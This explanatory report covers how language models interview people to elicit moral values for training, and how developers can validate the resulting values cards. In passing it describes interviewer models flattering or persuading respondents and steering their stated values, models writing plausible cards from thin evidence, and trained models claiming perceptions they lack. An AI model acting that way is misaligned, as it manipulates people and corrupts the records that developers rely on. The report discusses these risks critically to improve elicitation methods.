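# Eliciting human values through AI-conducted Socratic interviews, and validating them before training

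## What an AI-conducted values interview is and what it is for

An AI-conducted values interview is a conversation in which a language model asks a person a moral question, asks for the reasons behind their first answer, and writes a short record of what they care about. The model bases each follow-up question on what the person has just said. The interview is Socratic when the questions draw out and test the person's own reasons without supplying the answers. Developers can use many of these records to guide the training of another model.

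Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, printed one such conversation in full. They had GPT-4 interview 500 Americans about how ChatGPT should answer contentious questions, including one from a user who calls herself a Christian girl considering an abortion. One participant replied that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that life is sacred to God, and that she would be committing murder. A language model that graded the first replies rated this one the most ideological on the abortion question. The interviewer asked the participant about a time when she had made a decision by those values, and she answered with a commandment. It then asked what she had paid attention to when her faith guided a difficult decision. She said that she had once thought she was pregnant in college and would have had an abortion, being "more concerned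 about myself". Looking back, she remembered how scared she had been and how little she had considered the outcome. She said she now thinks of how others would feel. Her first reply hinted at none of this, and it is more useful than that reply for deciding how a chatbot should talk to a frightened girl.

### What ratings and written principles leave unknown

The best-known way to train a chat model on people's judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters, usually paid, compare several answers to the same prompt and mark which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a single score that predicts the raters' choices, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the chat model towards answers that score well. Some developers skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. Either way, the data don't include the reasons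 for the choices. A rater who prefers one reply to the girl may have liked its kindness, its mention of a pastor or simply its length. Klingefjord and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, argue that an auditor could read every comparison and still not know which values each one represents. They also point out that the raters are a small group of contractors who take instructions from an even smaller group of employees.

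Developers can instead write the principles down in a document called a constitution. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the original version of Constitutional AI, in which the model critiques and revises its own answers using a set of principles, and AI feedback replaces human ratings of outputs. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), a long document that explains its reasons has since replaced the list of standalone principles. Claude itself now uses that document to produce training data: material that helps it learn the constitution, conversations where the constitution might matter, answers in line with it, and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog also describes experiments in which researchers trained a base model on machine-written documents, some of them fictional stories and some directly about who Claude is.

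Anthropic favors giving models reasons because it thinks training on a narrow behavior can affect their behavior more broadly. The full text of the new document, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, contains an example. Suppose developers train a model always to recommend professional help when a user raises an emotional topic, even when that doesn't help the user. The model may learn more generally that it is the kind of entity that puts protecting itself first. Anthropic presents this as its current understanding, which could be wrong. If it is right, developers who want a model to act on the public's values need the public's reasons as well as its judgments.

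A constitution of this kind explains its authors' reasons. Anthropic names Amanda Askell as the primary author, with contributions from several colleagues. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports more than a dozen external reviewers and mentions a California judge and a Vatican official. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor and one of the reviewers, observed that Anthropic has been open about the document not "flowing from the governed". An earlier experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, asked members of the public to submit short statements and vote on each other's, and the organisers took principles from those with the broadest support. One of these statements was that the AI should be fun. Two people who voted for it may have meant quite different things, and the vote could not record what either of them meant.

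### Slogan, preference, rule and value

An interviewer that asks for reasons has to distinguish values from slogans, preferences and rules. A person who opposes abortion might offer any of these when asked how a chatbot should answer the girl. "Abortion is murder" is a slogan. It takes a side in a public argument but gives a model no guidance beyond the verdict. A preference, such as for restrictive abortion laws or for whichever of two draft replies discourages the girl more, attaches to particular outcomes and depends on what the person knows about the options. "Follow the word of the religious leader" is a rule. It directs conduct but doesn't help a girl who has no religious leader, or whose leader has nothing to say on the matter. Behind the rule there may be a value, which one participant in the 2024 study expressed roughly like this: help her find people in her life with more wisdom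 and experience, who can help her get perspective. A model can act on that value and also apply it to a student thinking of leaving school, and someone who supports abortion rights could hold it too.

Klingefjord and colleagues start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". They give the example of a person picking a restaurant in which to reconnect with a dear friend. One criterion is that the restaurant is open, but nobody cherishes that. The person may also want a place that allows the intimacy they seek in the friendship, which is worth upholding for its own sake. The interviewer asks what people attend to when they choose because this can reveal such criteria. The researchers concede that the line between instrumental and intrinsic is a bit vague. The lines between values and other categories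 are not much sharper. For example, the researchers classify "Pro-choice" as a rule, though many people would call it a slogan.

The definition also changes religious claims in a way that a believer may not accept. Towards the end of the abortion interview, the model offered the participant a record under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She agreed, provided that the user was a Christian. She said that other religions were false and that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to adhere to theirs would violate her own. The interviewer replied that the record concerned only her personal values. But she believed the commandment was true, and recording it as something she attends to when choosing changes her claim. A fair defence of the format is that a model serving the whole public cannot adopt her theology, while other people might share the things she attends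 to. On that defence, the record is a translation of what she said and needs to be checked.

### From interview to training

The 2024 paper divides aligning a model with human values into three stages: eliciting values from people, reconciling those values into an alignment target, and training a model to meet that target. An alignment target is a data structure that developers can turn into a training objective, such as a list of principles or the moral graph that Klingefjord and colleagues built. The moral graph is a network whose links record which values participants judged wiser than others in a given context. The researchers carried out the first two stages and left the third for later work.

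*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* proposes, among other things, that an alignment target should be legitimate, meaning that the people a model affects recognise and endorse the values in it, and robust, meaning that a resourceful outsider would find it hard to sway. Both depend heavily on the interview. A respondent is unlikely to endorse a value that the interviewer misunderstood, and an interviewer that steers respondents also sways the target.

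This report mainly covers the first stage and the checks on it. Errors in that stage are hard to trace after training, because a model that behaves oddly may have learned a wrong value or learned a right one badly. Models can indeed learn the right values badly. Neerav Kingsland, of Anthropic's internal think tank, told the Harvard audience that he would not claim Claude follows its constitution "100 percent of the time".

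### Older forms of the interview

In Plato's early dialogues, Socrates cross-examines people who think they know what courage or piety is. His method, called *elenchus* in Greek, is to take a person's claim, get agreement to further statements that seem harmless, and show that these contradict the claim. In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates compares himself to a midwife because he has no wisdom of his own to deliver, but helps others bring forth their ideas and then tests whether the ideas are sound. The *Meno* gives a reason for caution, because in it an enslaved boy works out how to double a square largely by agreeing to questions that already contain much of the geometry.

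Wu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, gave language models a Socratic persona built on both ideas. It declines to give direct answers and asks questions, such as which premises a conclusion rests on. They wanted the assistant to promote moral growth by departing from the user's expectations at critical moments, so that the user thinks again. This purpose conflicts with recording what people value, because if good questions improve the respondent's thinking, the record describes the respondent after the improvement.

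The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg developed the Moral Judgment Interview to study how people reason about morals. In its most famous story, Heinz cannot afford a drug that might save his dying wife, and the interviewer asks whether he should steal it. The interviewer then asks why, and whether the answer would change if Heinz did not love his wife or if the dying person were a stranger. Scorers assign a stage of moral development based on the person's reasoning rather than the yes or no answer. Values interviews keep Kohlberg's practice of asking for reasons and varying the case, but they drop the stages because their purpose is to record what a person values, not how maturely the person reasons about it.

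AI-conducted values interviews take their format from the semi-structured interview in social research, where the researcher asks a fixed list of questions and can probe each answer. In *Automated Interviewer or Augmented Survey?*, Cuevas, Brown and colleagues (2023) used this format in a chatbot. It asked three scripted questions, followed each with two probes that a language model wrote in response to the participant's reply, and ended with a summary for the participant to confirm or dispute.

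### What a model adds, and what it puts at risk

Interview studies tend to be small because human interviewers are slow and expensive. A model removes most of that limit. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages in one week of December 2025. The study is better evidence of how widely a model can interview people than of their ethics, because it asked about their hopes and fears for AI rather than their moral values, and every respondent was already a Claude user. It also shows how a follow-up question can reveal the aim behind a first answer. Many people began by talking about productivity, and when the interviewer asked what that would make possible for them, a wish to automate e-mails turned into a wish for more time with family.

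It is less certain how much adaptive probing adds in general. Cuevas and colleagues randomly assigned 399 people to a fully scripted chatbot or to one of two versions that used 2023 language models. Probing improved people's experience of the conversation, but the study found only limited evidence that it produced richer answers. The Irish Times' *Would you tell an AI interviewer what you really think?* (2026) reports that Nesta, a British innovation agency, also got short, thin answers at first, and that some respondents looked up the "right" answers with ChatGPT. Results improved once people could reply by voice note. People can also answer in the language they are most comfortable with, and Nesta's chief technology officer says that interviews in languages other than English now yield far more than face-to-face ones did. People sceptical of AI still tend to give short answers.

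People also adjust their answers to whoever is asking. In Britain's Skills and Employment Survey, 14 per cent of those interviewed face to face in 2024 said they were dissatisfied with their jobs, against 23 per cent of those who filled in a parallel web survey. An AI interviewer may reduce this effect, and a few of Nesta's respondents did find it less judgmental than a person. But language models can also influence answers. They tend towards sycophancy, agreeing with and praising the person they are talking to, and they can be persuasive. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) points to their capacity to tailor examples and counterarguments to one person's doubts during a conversation. A human interviewer's bad habit affects only a few dozen interviews, and colleagues with other habits may offset it, whereas one model working from one prompt brings the same bias to all 80,000.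 Adding respondents does not average that bias out.

### Four questions about a recorded value

Before anyone trains a model on a recorded value, it is reasonable to ask whether the record matches what the person said. The record from the abortion interview lists "feelings of loyalty and blessing", which the participant never mentioned, and omits how others would feel, which she did mention. Researchers usually check a summary by showing it to respondents and asking whether it is right, a method called member checking.

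A faithful record may still capture a passing mood, so researchers next test whether the value is stable over time by asking the same people the same questions again later. Test-retest reliability measures how closely the two sets of answers match.

A value that guides someone's choices should also show up in choices the interview didn't cover. To test this, someone working only from the interview record predicts how the respondent will judge a held-out case, a situation that did not come up in the conversation. The researcher then compares the prediction with the respondent's actual judgment. This test may matter most to developers, because a trained model will operate almost entirely in situations that no respondent discussed.

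None of the other checks can show whether the interview itself produced the value. A respondent whom the model had talked into a new value might approve the summary, repeat the value a month later and judge new cases by it. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) claims in its title that such changes can last. Other changes may be mere compliance, where people adjust their answers but keep their old view. Researchers can estimate the interview's effect with a randomised comparison, in which they ask everyone the same moral questions twice and randomly choose who has the interview in between. The difference between the groups estimates how far the interview moved people on average, but it cannot identify which individual records the interview altered.

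## Deciding whom to ask and what to record

Developers have to decide whom the interviewer model will interview and what it will record before the interviews begin. Later checks cannot make up for a bad decision on either. Researchers who go back to respondents after a month still learn nothing about people who never took part, and respondents can correct a record only if its format can express what they meant.

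### Whom to ask

The easiest place to find respondents is an online panel, a company's list of people who answer surveys for money. Researchers recruit from the list until their sample matches the population on certain traits. Klingefjord and colleagues used Prolific's panel to find 500 Americans representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Park, Zou and colleagues also set quotas for race, region and education when they recruited 1,052 American adults for two-hour voice interviews with an AI (*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, 2024).

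A quota balances only the traits it includes, and those may have little to do with values. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a language model could predict people's ratings from different kinds of information about them. Demographic facts helped with a survey of political opinion, mainly because political affiliation predicts so much there, but added little for judgments of hate speech or toxic conversations. Grouping people by the values that best explained their ratings worked better. Just two such groups preserved 60 per cent of the useful information about the toxicity raters and 51 per cent for political opinion. A values study could use a pilot to find groups like these and then make sure that the main sample includes them all.

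The 2024 study also let participants choose which of three questions to discuss: the Christian girl's question about abortion, one from the parent of a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, and one about the weapons that the January 6 rioters used. The 500 people as a whole matched the country, but those who chose abortion may not have. Assigning questions at random would fix this, but some people would then be interviewed about things they have never considered. Cost limited the study to Americans, and the researchers do not know how well their process would work in countries such as Nigeria or China.

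A company can reach its own users more easily, as Anthropic did. That leaves out people who refuse to use the product, people who tried it and disliked it, and people who don't use it but are affected by it, such as the girl's parents. If a chatbot lectures its users, those who hate lectures will leave, and a survey of the rest will make lecturing look acceptable. Some researchers skip the formal interview and infer values from casual chat. *AI and My Values* (2026) notes that this requires users to share personal information freely with an AI companion, so it suits people who are comfortable doing that.

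People who have faced the decision themselves know things that most of the public does not. Klingefjord and colleagues identified such people by searching the finished conversations for participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion, rather than recruiting them separately. They found 60 conversations containing 20 distinct values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in about 13 of the conversations (22 per cent). The researchers oppose choosing experts in advance because it prevents new expertise from being recognised. But a general sample includes experienced people only by chance. If one person in fifty has been through something, 500 interviews will include about ten such people, and some will not want to tell a chatbot about it. Clinics and support groups could help researchers find more, though each would tend to supply people with a particular view of what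 happened to them. A sensible compromise is to interview a general sample, recruit extra people with experience, and label their records so that others can see what difference they made.

In all of these samples, some people start the interview but do not finish. Suppose 600 people start, 500 finish, and 350 of the finishers, or 70 per cent, hold a certain value. Among everyone who started, the share could be anywhere from 58 per cent, if none of the 100 who left held the value, to 75 per cent, if all of them did. Interviewing more people doesn't narrow that range unless a smaller share of them leave. In the 2024 study, 97 per cent of participants reached a finished record. The other 3 per cent, about 15 people, are a small loss unless they were the people whose convictions did not fit the format.

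Studies tend to lose more participants when they need people to come back. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 people in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of chatbot replies. They mention a follow-up that re-recruited 530 PRISM participants two years after the original study.

People who distrust AI may be missing from the sample, because they can decline when they learn that a chatbot will ask the questions. Neither the 2024 study nor Park and colleagues' set a quota for attitudes to AI, so their samples could match the population on every listed trait and still lack these people. Their absence matters more than it would in most surveys, because the interviews are about how AI should behave. The 2024 interviewer asked what ChatGPT should consider when it answers the girl, which assumes that it should answer. Yet one statement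 from Collective Constitutional AI was that the AI should not give advice. Researchers could ask about trust in AI when they recruit, set a quota for it, and offer a human interviewer to people who would otherwise refuse.

### How a values card is built

The 2024 study recorded each value on a values card, which has a title, a short summary and a list of what the person attends to when choosing by that value. The format starts from Taylor's definition of values as criteria of choice that are not merely instrumental. Taylor thought of values as a language for evaluating options, in which one option looks noble and another mundane. His definition helps explain what a value is, but an interviewer can't work out from it what to ask for.

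For that, Klingefjord and colleagues turned to theories that treat a decision as a series of smaller ones. A person considers an option, keeps or rejects it by some criterion, and moves on to the next. What people attend to therefore reveals their criteria, which the researchers call *attentional policies*. Someone deciding how to answer the girl might look for ways to empathise with her, mentors who could guide her, and wording short enough that she will read to the end.

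A filter then removes the criteria that are only means to an end. It would normally remove short wording, for example, since few people care about it for its own sake. The remaining criteria are *constitutive*, meaning the person considers attending to them part of living well. On this account, a value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that a person often uses together in the same kind of choice.

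During the interview, the model asks what the person attended to in real decisions and checks that the answers are constitutive, meaning that these things matter to the person in themselves and not only as a means to something else. A separate prompt turns the answers into a card, which the respondent can edit. The important part of the card is the list of what the person attended to. In a talk about the work, Klingefjord told the audience that they could ignore the title and description, because a model generates them.

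### Three ways to be honest

The researchers illustrate the format with three cards that most people would label "honesty". In "Epistemic Humility", the person attends to doubts that come from the limits of their methods, and to the difference between facts and speculation. "Honest Exchange" is about how the other person might misread one's words, and lists precise phrasings and openings for them to share what they know. "Embodied Authenticity" lists bodily sensations of openness or constriction, and chances to speak from the heart even when that is risky.

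If a friend asked each of these people whether her first novel was ready for publishers, the first might say that he has read few novels of this kind and can only vouch for the dialogue. The second might ask what she is hoping for, then choose words she wouldn't mistake for a verdict on her talent. The third might tell her that the book didn't move him. A developer who had recorded only the word "honesty" would count all three as holding the same principle, and a model trained on that record could give any of the three replies.

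A respondent can read the card in a minute and strike out a line. Two people can compare cards to see whether they mean the same thing, and a rater can check a chatbot's reply against it line by line. But the card leaves out the events behind the value, such as the college pregnancy scare in the abortion interview. It also doesn't record how strongly the person holds the value, or which line should give way when two conflict. Conditions can be lost too, as that participant's restriction to fellow Christians was.

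Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether a card written about one question would seem wise for another. Participants endorsed 38.2 per cent of the cards they saw from their own question and 38.3 per cent of those from the other two. The researchers take this as evidence that the cards generalise. However, the software had picked cards that resembled the participant's own value, so participants may rarely have seen cards irrelevant to the question. The equal rates could also mean that the cards were too general to suit one situation more than another.

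### Predictions, transcripts and principles

A developer could skip the card and build a system that predicts each person's answers in new cases. It is possible to measure exactly how much a given record helps with this. Sorensen and colleagues trained language models to give a probability to each possible answer, with and without information about the person. The measure is the fall in the model's average surprise at the answers people really gave:

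information in a record = average of −log p(answer | question) − average of −log p(answer | question, record)

If the model gives someone's actual answer a probability of 0.4 without the record and 0.5 with it, the surprise falls from 0.92 to 0.69 (in natural logarithms), and the record is worth about 0.22 for that question.

A person's own earlier ratings were generally the most useful record, followed by a value profile, which is a free-text description of values that a model had inferred from those ratings. In the four larger datasets, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept over 70 per cent of the information in the ratings. This is encouraging for written records, but a profile based on an interview rather than ratings might do better or worse.

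Prediction can test a record without relying on the respondent's opinion of it, but it does not show why the respondent gave an answer. A system that guesses someone's views from their political party may be right most of the time without representing any of their values, and it gives the respondent nothing to read or correct. In some tasks, it is also hard to predict an individual's answers more accurately than a good guess about people in general would. When Chen and colleagues predicted which chatbot replies people would choose, information about the individual improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's choices improved it by 1.11 points. Replies to ordinary requests may therefore be poor test material for values records, because a bad record would score almost as well as a good one.

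Keeping the whole transcript preserves everything the respondent said. Anyone who doubts a summary can check it against the respondent's words, and a better model can reread them later. Park and colleagues found that a model imitating a person from a transcript predicted survey answers more accurately than one that had only demographics, though it was no better at predicting choices in economic games. But their transcripts averaged 6,491 words. Few respondents would check that much text, and 500 such transcripts come to over three million words. A transcript also doesn't mark which statements the person stands by. The abortion interview contains both "You would be committing murder" and the later remark about thinking of how others would feel, and a model trained on the transcript would have to choose between them in a way that nobody could inspect. Life stories also raise a privacy problem,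 since they can cover matters such as arrests, which Park and colleagues asked about.

A free-text principle, such as "be helpful to users", is the easiest record to make. Everyone can read it, vote on it and propose changes, but, like the statement that the AI should be fun, it doesn't record what each supporter meant. Adding a page of explanation preserves more of that meaning.

### The argument for structured records

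In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make the most general case for a format like the card. They want to align AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value, and they think neither preference rankings nor plain text can carry the necessary information. A ranking that puts career before relationships looks the same whether the person is ambitious or pressured by others. If two groups rank free speech and content moderation in opposite orders, the rankings omit the reasons the groups could have debated.

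Their example of the problem with plain text is a student who asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. A model told to be helpful could supply the answers so that the student passes, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without giving the answers. Slogans are also ambiguous. "Abolish the Police" may express loyalty to a group or a worked-out view about community safety, and the text alone doesn't show which. They instead propose what they call thick models of value, which are formats that restrict what can count as a value and how values relate to each other, much as a grammar restricts sentences without dictating what people say. Values cards are one of their main examples.

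The criticism of plain text is stronger than the evidence that cards fix its problems. A card's lines are also plain text, and a model has to interpret "opportunities to speak from the heart" just as it has to interpret "be honest". The lines help because they are more specific, but an ordinary paragraph could be equally specific. Edelman and colleagues also complain that plain text makes it hard to tell a user's own view from a suggestion the user merely accepted. A card that a model drafts and a respondent approves has the same problem.

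Klingefjord and colleagues compared their process with the voting used in Collective Constitutional AI, which they ran on two further samples of 300 people. Participants rated the interview process higher on all the relevant survey questions. But it differed from the voting in many ways besides the card, so the result doesn't show that the card format caused the higher ratings. A fairer test would be to write up the same interviews as cards and as paragraphs of equal length, then see which guided a model better. *Full-Stack Alignment* itself describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical" and lists as an open question whether values recorded this way can reliably guide AI agents in ways that users would endorse. It shares three authors with the 2024 paper, so it is not independent support for the card.

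### What the card takes for granted

The card relies on people knowing what they attend to, which psychologists have long doubted. Chen and colleagues summarise a classic argument by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) that people have limited access to the causes of their judgments and fill the gap with plausible theories. The results from Chen and colleagues partly support the doubt. PRISM participants first said how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, and then rated replies. Features that were not in the survey, including length and formatting, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures of the seven qualities. A person may know that she chose the reply that seemed more helpful without knowing that its length made it seem so.

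Other results are more favourable to the card. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, participants reported how much weight they had given each feature when choosing between options. The average correlation between those reports and the weights that best fitted their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies, and a sample of decision scientists had expected people to know much less. But these were controlled experiments about recent choices, and a values interview may ask someone to remember what mattered in a decision ten years ago. Chen and colleagues also found that specific requests were more informative than general priorities. People who asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, did give length less weight in their ratings. That favours a list of concrete things over a word like "honesty", and it counts against vague lines on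 a card.

Some respondents will describe what they think they should attend to rather than what they actually attend to. Developers may accept this, since they might prefer a model that follows people's ideals to one that copies their habits. If so, they should present the card as an aspiration, not a description of how the person chooses.

The filter is hard to apply because the line between instrumental and intrinsic values is vague, as the 2024 paper acknowledges. One card in its parenting example is called "Inspiring Discipline", and a story that the model generated to compare it with "Igniting Curiosity" explains that the real reason for wanting discipline was a sense of achievement. On that reading, discipline is a means and perhaps should not have passed the filter, though a parent who thinks a disciplined life is good in itself would disagree. Religious obedience may be the opposite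 case, a value wrongly excluded. The paper treats "follow the word of the religious leader" as a rule, but a believer may regard obedience as part of living well, which is the paper's own test for what is constitutive.

This vagueness would skew the whole collection if the model were biased against duty or tradition, though it would do little harm if borderline cases fell evenly on both sides. Researchers can guard against such bias by keeping the rejected criteria, having people from different traditions classify a sample of them, and publishing how often those people agree with the model.

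Finally, a value that suits a human adviser may not suit an AI. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they asked people what they themselves would attend to, and that an AI's proper role, in therapy for example, may differ from a human's. One of their cards, "Igniting Curiosity", would have ChatGPT attend to moments when the user's eyes light up, which it cannot see in a text chat. Another, "Embodied Authenticity", depends on sensations in the body. A model trained on either card might learn to claim perceptions that it doesn't have.

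Other values suit an individual adviser but not a system that talks to hundreds of millions of people. A woman who urges a frightened friend to come to her church is one voice among several in that friend's life. A chatbot that gave everyone the same advice would have far more influence than any friend. The interviewer could therefore ask respondents what they would attend to themselves, and then what they would want an AI to attend to in the same conversation. If the answers differ, the record should include both, because a developer who sees only the first may train a model to behave in a way that the respondent would accept from a friend but not from an AI.

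## Asking the questions

Once researchers have chosen their respondents and a format for the record, most AI-conducted interviews follow similar steps. The interviewer model describes a situation, takes a first answer, asks follow-up questions, decides when to stop, and drafts a record for the respondent to correct. The values-card interview that Klingefjord and colleagues described in 2024 applies each of these steps to moral questions.

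### The opening and the first answer

The opening message quoted a user's question to ChatGPT and asked the participant what the response should take into account. It did not ask whether abortion is wrong or whether the parents of the ten-year-old are too soft on him. The question didn't require participants to take a side, though they still could, as one woman did when she wrote that the girl would be committing murder.

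The opening question is the only one an interviewer can ask everyone in the same words. *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) describes an open-source platform for AI interviews in which the researcher writes the first question and the model writes the follow-ups. If the model wrote the first question too, nobody could tell whether two people's first answers differed because of their views or because of the wording.

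People usually answer the opening question with a goal, a norm, a rule or a slogan, according to Klingefjord and colleagues. Few describe what they attend to when they choose. The interviewer therefore uses the first answer to decide what to ask next.

### Four probes

The researchers gave GPT-4 four ways to follow up. Suppose a participant has chosen the question about homework and says that children need discipline, so the parent should take the computer away. (The sample questions below are illustrations, not quotations from the study.)

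The interviewer usually starts with *similar choices*, asking what the person pays attention to when making choices based on the value they are describing. It might ask, "When you decide how firm to be with a child, what do you look for?" A participant who has raised children may answer at once that she looks for signs that the child is tired rather than defiant.

If the person answers with a rule or a slogan, the interviewer can ask about the *underlying good*, which is what the rule is meant to make possible. For example, the interviewer might ask a parent, "When taking the computer away is the right thing to do, what good does it make possible?" Parents who give the same rule may have different values behind it. One might say that the boy will learn he can finish something hard, and another that the family will eat together again.

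Some people can't answer either question in general terms. The interviewer can then ask about a time in the *person's own history* when they lived by the value or one like it: "Can you tell me about a time when you held a child to a rule, and what you were paying attention to?" If they can't think of one, the interviewer can ask about an *admired person* who lives by the value: "Is there a teacher or parent you admire for the way they handled this, and what would they notice about this boy?"

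Some probes give stronger evidence than others. A story about the respondent's own life at least describes a choice they made, though they may remember it as neater than it was. An answer about an admired teacher is a guess about what the teacher noticed, and it may reveal an ideal that the respondent has never acted on. Developers may want such ideals, but the record should show which probe produced each line so that they can tell ideals from reported choices.

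GPT-4 did not have to use the probes in a fixed order. In the abortion interview, the participant answered with a slogan, and GPT-4 went straight to asking about her personal history. It had to ask twice for a story before she told one. It sent six follow-up messages before it produced a card. All but the first contained two questions, which can make it unclear which one an answer addresses. The last two messages asked whether the things the participant had mentioned helped her find the right path and feel more confident, which were easy questions to say yes to. GPT-4 may have asked them to follow its instruction to check that these things mattered to her in themselves.

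Some participants saw a card that the model had written from someone else's answers. After the model drafted a card for a participant, the software looked for a similar card from an earlier participant, and a model judged whether the two expressed the same value. If they did, the participant saw the earlier card and said how well it represented what they cared about. This kept the collection small, and the 500 interviews produced 85 distinct values.

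### What the 97 per cent does not show

In this trial, 97 per cent of participants reached a values card, including people who had begun with a line such as "Abortion is murder". The median participant spent 15 minutes on the whole process, which included the interview, judging whether characters in three short stories had become wiser by moving from one value to another, and choosing which of other people's values were wise to apply. The process used about 35,000 tokens, or pieces of words, per person, which is a small cost for a company that already runs chatbots.

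The figure shows that a model can get almost anyone on a paid panel to finish a short interview about a divisive subject. That was not obvious beforehand, since people might have refused to go beyond their slogans. But it is little evidence of the quality of the results. The interviewer had instructions to keep asking until it could confidently write a card, and a fluent model can write a plausible card from very little. Even an interview that went badly could therefore end with a card and count towards the 97 per cent.

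The woman in the abortion interview is an example, since she reached a card that left out her restriction to fellow Christians.

The trial also had no comparison group that went through the same steps with a simpler interviewer. A web form that asked everyone the four probes in order might have produced cards for as many people. The interviewer also had no way to report that it had found no value, so the high completion rate was partly a result of the design. That rate would be more informative if the model could end an interview without recording a value and sometimes did.

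### Open questions, yes-or-no questions and invented cases

The four probes all ask people to describe what matters to them. An interviewer can also present cases and ask people to judge them. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches under the name *generative active task elicitation* (GATE), which they first released in 2023.

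They treat a person's judgments as an unknown function *f*, which takes a situation and returns that person's verdict. The interview produces a specification *s*, which in their experiments is simply the transcript. A predictor then uses *s* to guess the person's verdicts on new situations. A good interviewer should make the following quantity small, on average across people:

α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

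C(s) is the effort the interview takes from the respondent, measured in minutes or words, for example. A is the distance between the person's real verdicts and the predictor's guesses, written f̂(s). The weights α and β express how much the researcher cares about each. Another question is worth asking only if, after weighting, it improves the predictions by more than it adds to the respondent's effort. Li and colleagues fixed the interview time at five minutes, told GPT-4 to generate whatever question would reveal the most beyond what it had already asked, and compared the resulting predictions. They did not calculate the trade-off for each question.

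GPT-4 interviewed people in one of three styles. In the first, it asked open questions, which can reveal considerations nobody planned for but may be too broad to answer easily. In the second, it asked only yes-or-no questions, which take less effort to answer and can still be quite general. In the third, it invented edge cases for the person to judge. The example in the prompt was whether it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread if you are starving and the bread would otherwise go to waste. People could reply at any length in all three styles.

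The researchers had also tried letting people converse freely with the model. It repeated itself, became incoherent, or followed the latest answer so far that it lost track of the task, so they confined it to one type of question at a time. The open-source model Mixtral showed a similar weakness in a separate test about reading habits. After a user mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, it asked about little else for more than ten turns. When the user begged to talk about running instead, it asked whether running might build resilience for emergencies. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may stay on task better, but a values interviewer could make the same mistake less noticeably by spending the whole interview on the first value a person mentions.

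The moral experiment was about when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. It had 121 participants, all English speakers from Prolific. Thirty-one answered open questions, 30 answered yes-or-no questions and 30 judged invented cases. The other 30, the comparison group, had no interviewer and spent up to five minutes writing a paragraph about their views.

Everyone then judged the same 28 situations, which the researchers had written to draw on a range of moral philosophies. In one, someone had previously stolen the bread from the person who now wants to take it. GPT-4 used each person's transcript or paragraph to estimate the probability that they would find the theft acceptable in each situation. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. The researchers repeated this with the transcript as it stood after each minute and measured the area under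 the curve of scores over time, so methods that elicited useful information early received more credit.

With any of the three kinds of interview, GPT-4 predicted people's moral judgments significantly better than it could without any information about them, but not significantly better than it did with the written paragraphs. On a narrow and familiar question, then, a model may learn no more from five minutes of questioning than from five minutes of unaided writing. Open questions did beat the alternatives in two other tasks, predicting which articles people would want to read and which strings of text they would accept as e-mail addresses.

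Groups of about 30 are too small to reveal a modest difference, so this result doesn't prove that interviews add nothing. Li and colleagues also call their moral task very simplistic. Most people already have something to say about stealing bread, but fewer have thought about what a chatbot should consider when it answers a pregnant girl.

Other results from the study suggest how an interviewer can help. People who had written paragraphs about the bread rated how well they had covered the important issues at 5.4 out of 7 on average. They lowered this to 4.8 after the 28 cases showed them things they had overlooked. In the e-mail task, one person wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and then accepted one ending in ".edu". People make the same mistake with moral rules. Someone may say that lying is always wrong and then approve of lying to a burglar about who is at home.

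A values interview can combine these methods by starting with open questions, which are better suited to finding out what a person attends to, and then using one or two invented cases to show where a stated value stops applying. If the parent who values discipline learns that the boy is avoiding homework because he can't read well, she may add a line to her card that she wouldn't have thought to offer. Researchers should keep these cases out of later tests of the record, because they helped produce it and are no longer held out.

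### When to stop

Each of these designs uses a different rule for ending the interview, and the rule affects what ends up in the record. Klingefjord and colleagues let the model stop when it was confident that it could write a card. This keeps interviews short and lets an articulate respondent finish quickly. But the model may become confident too early, especially if the first few answers resemble a familiar type. If a respondent mentions "Bible" and "sacred", the model may write "Religious Adherence" before she has said what is particular about her faith.

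Li and colleagues stopped after five minutes, which is fair when comparing methods but can cut off a slow typist mid-story. They found that predictions improved quickly and then levelled off, so further questions might not have been worthwhile. Their tasks were simple, though, and a person's values about abortion or child-rearing may take longer to come out. To find out how long, researchers running a pilot study could have a model predict each respondent's verdicts on a few cases after every answer, note when the predictions stop changing, and set the usual interview length from that.

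Geiecke and Jaravel limited the main part of the interview to around 30 questions and let respondents stop at any time. They also told the model to ask, before finishing, whether the respondent wanted to discuss anything else. This question gives people a last chance to raise what the interviewer missed. Some will say no because they are tired, so it works better alongside another stopping rule than on its own.

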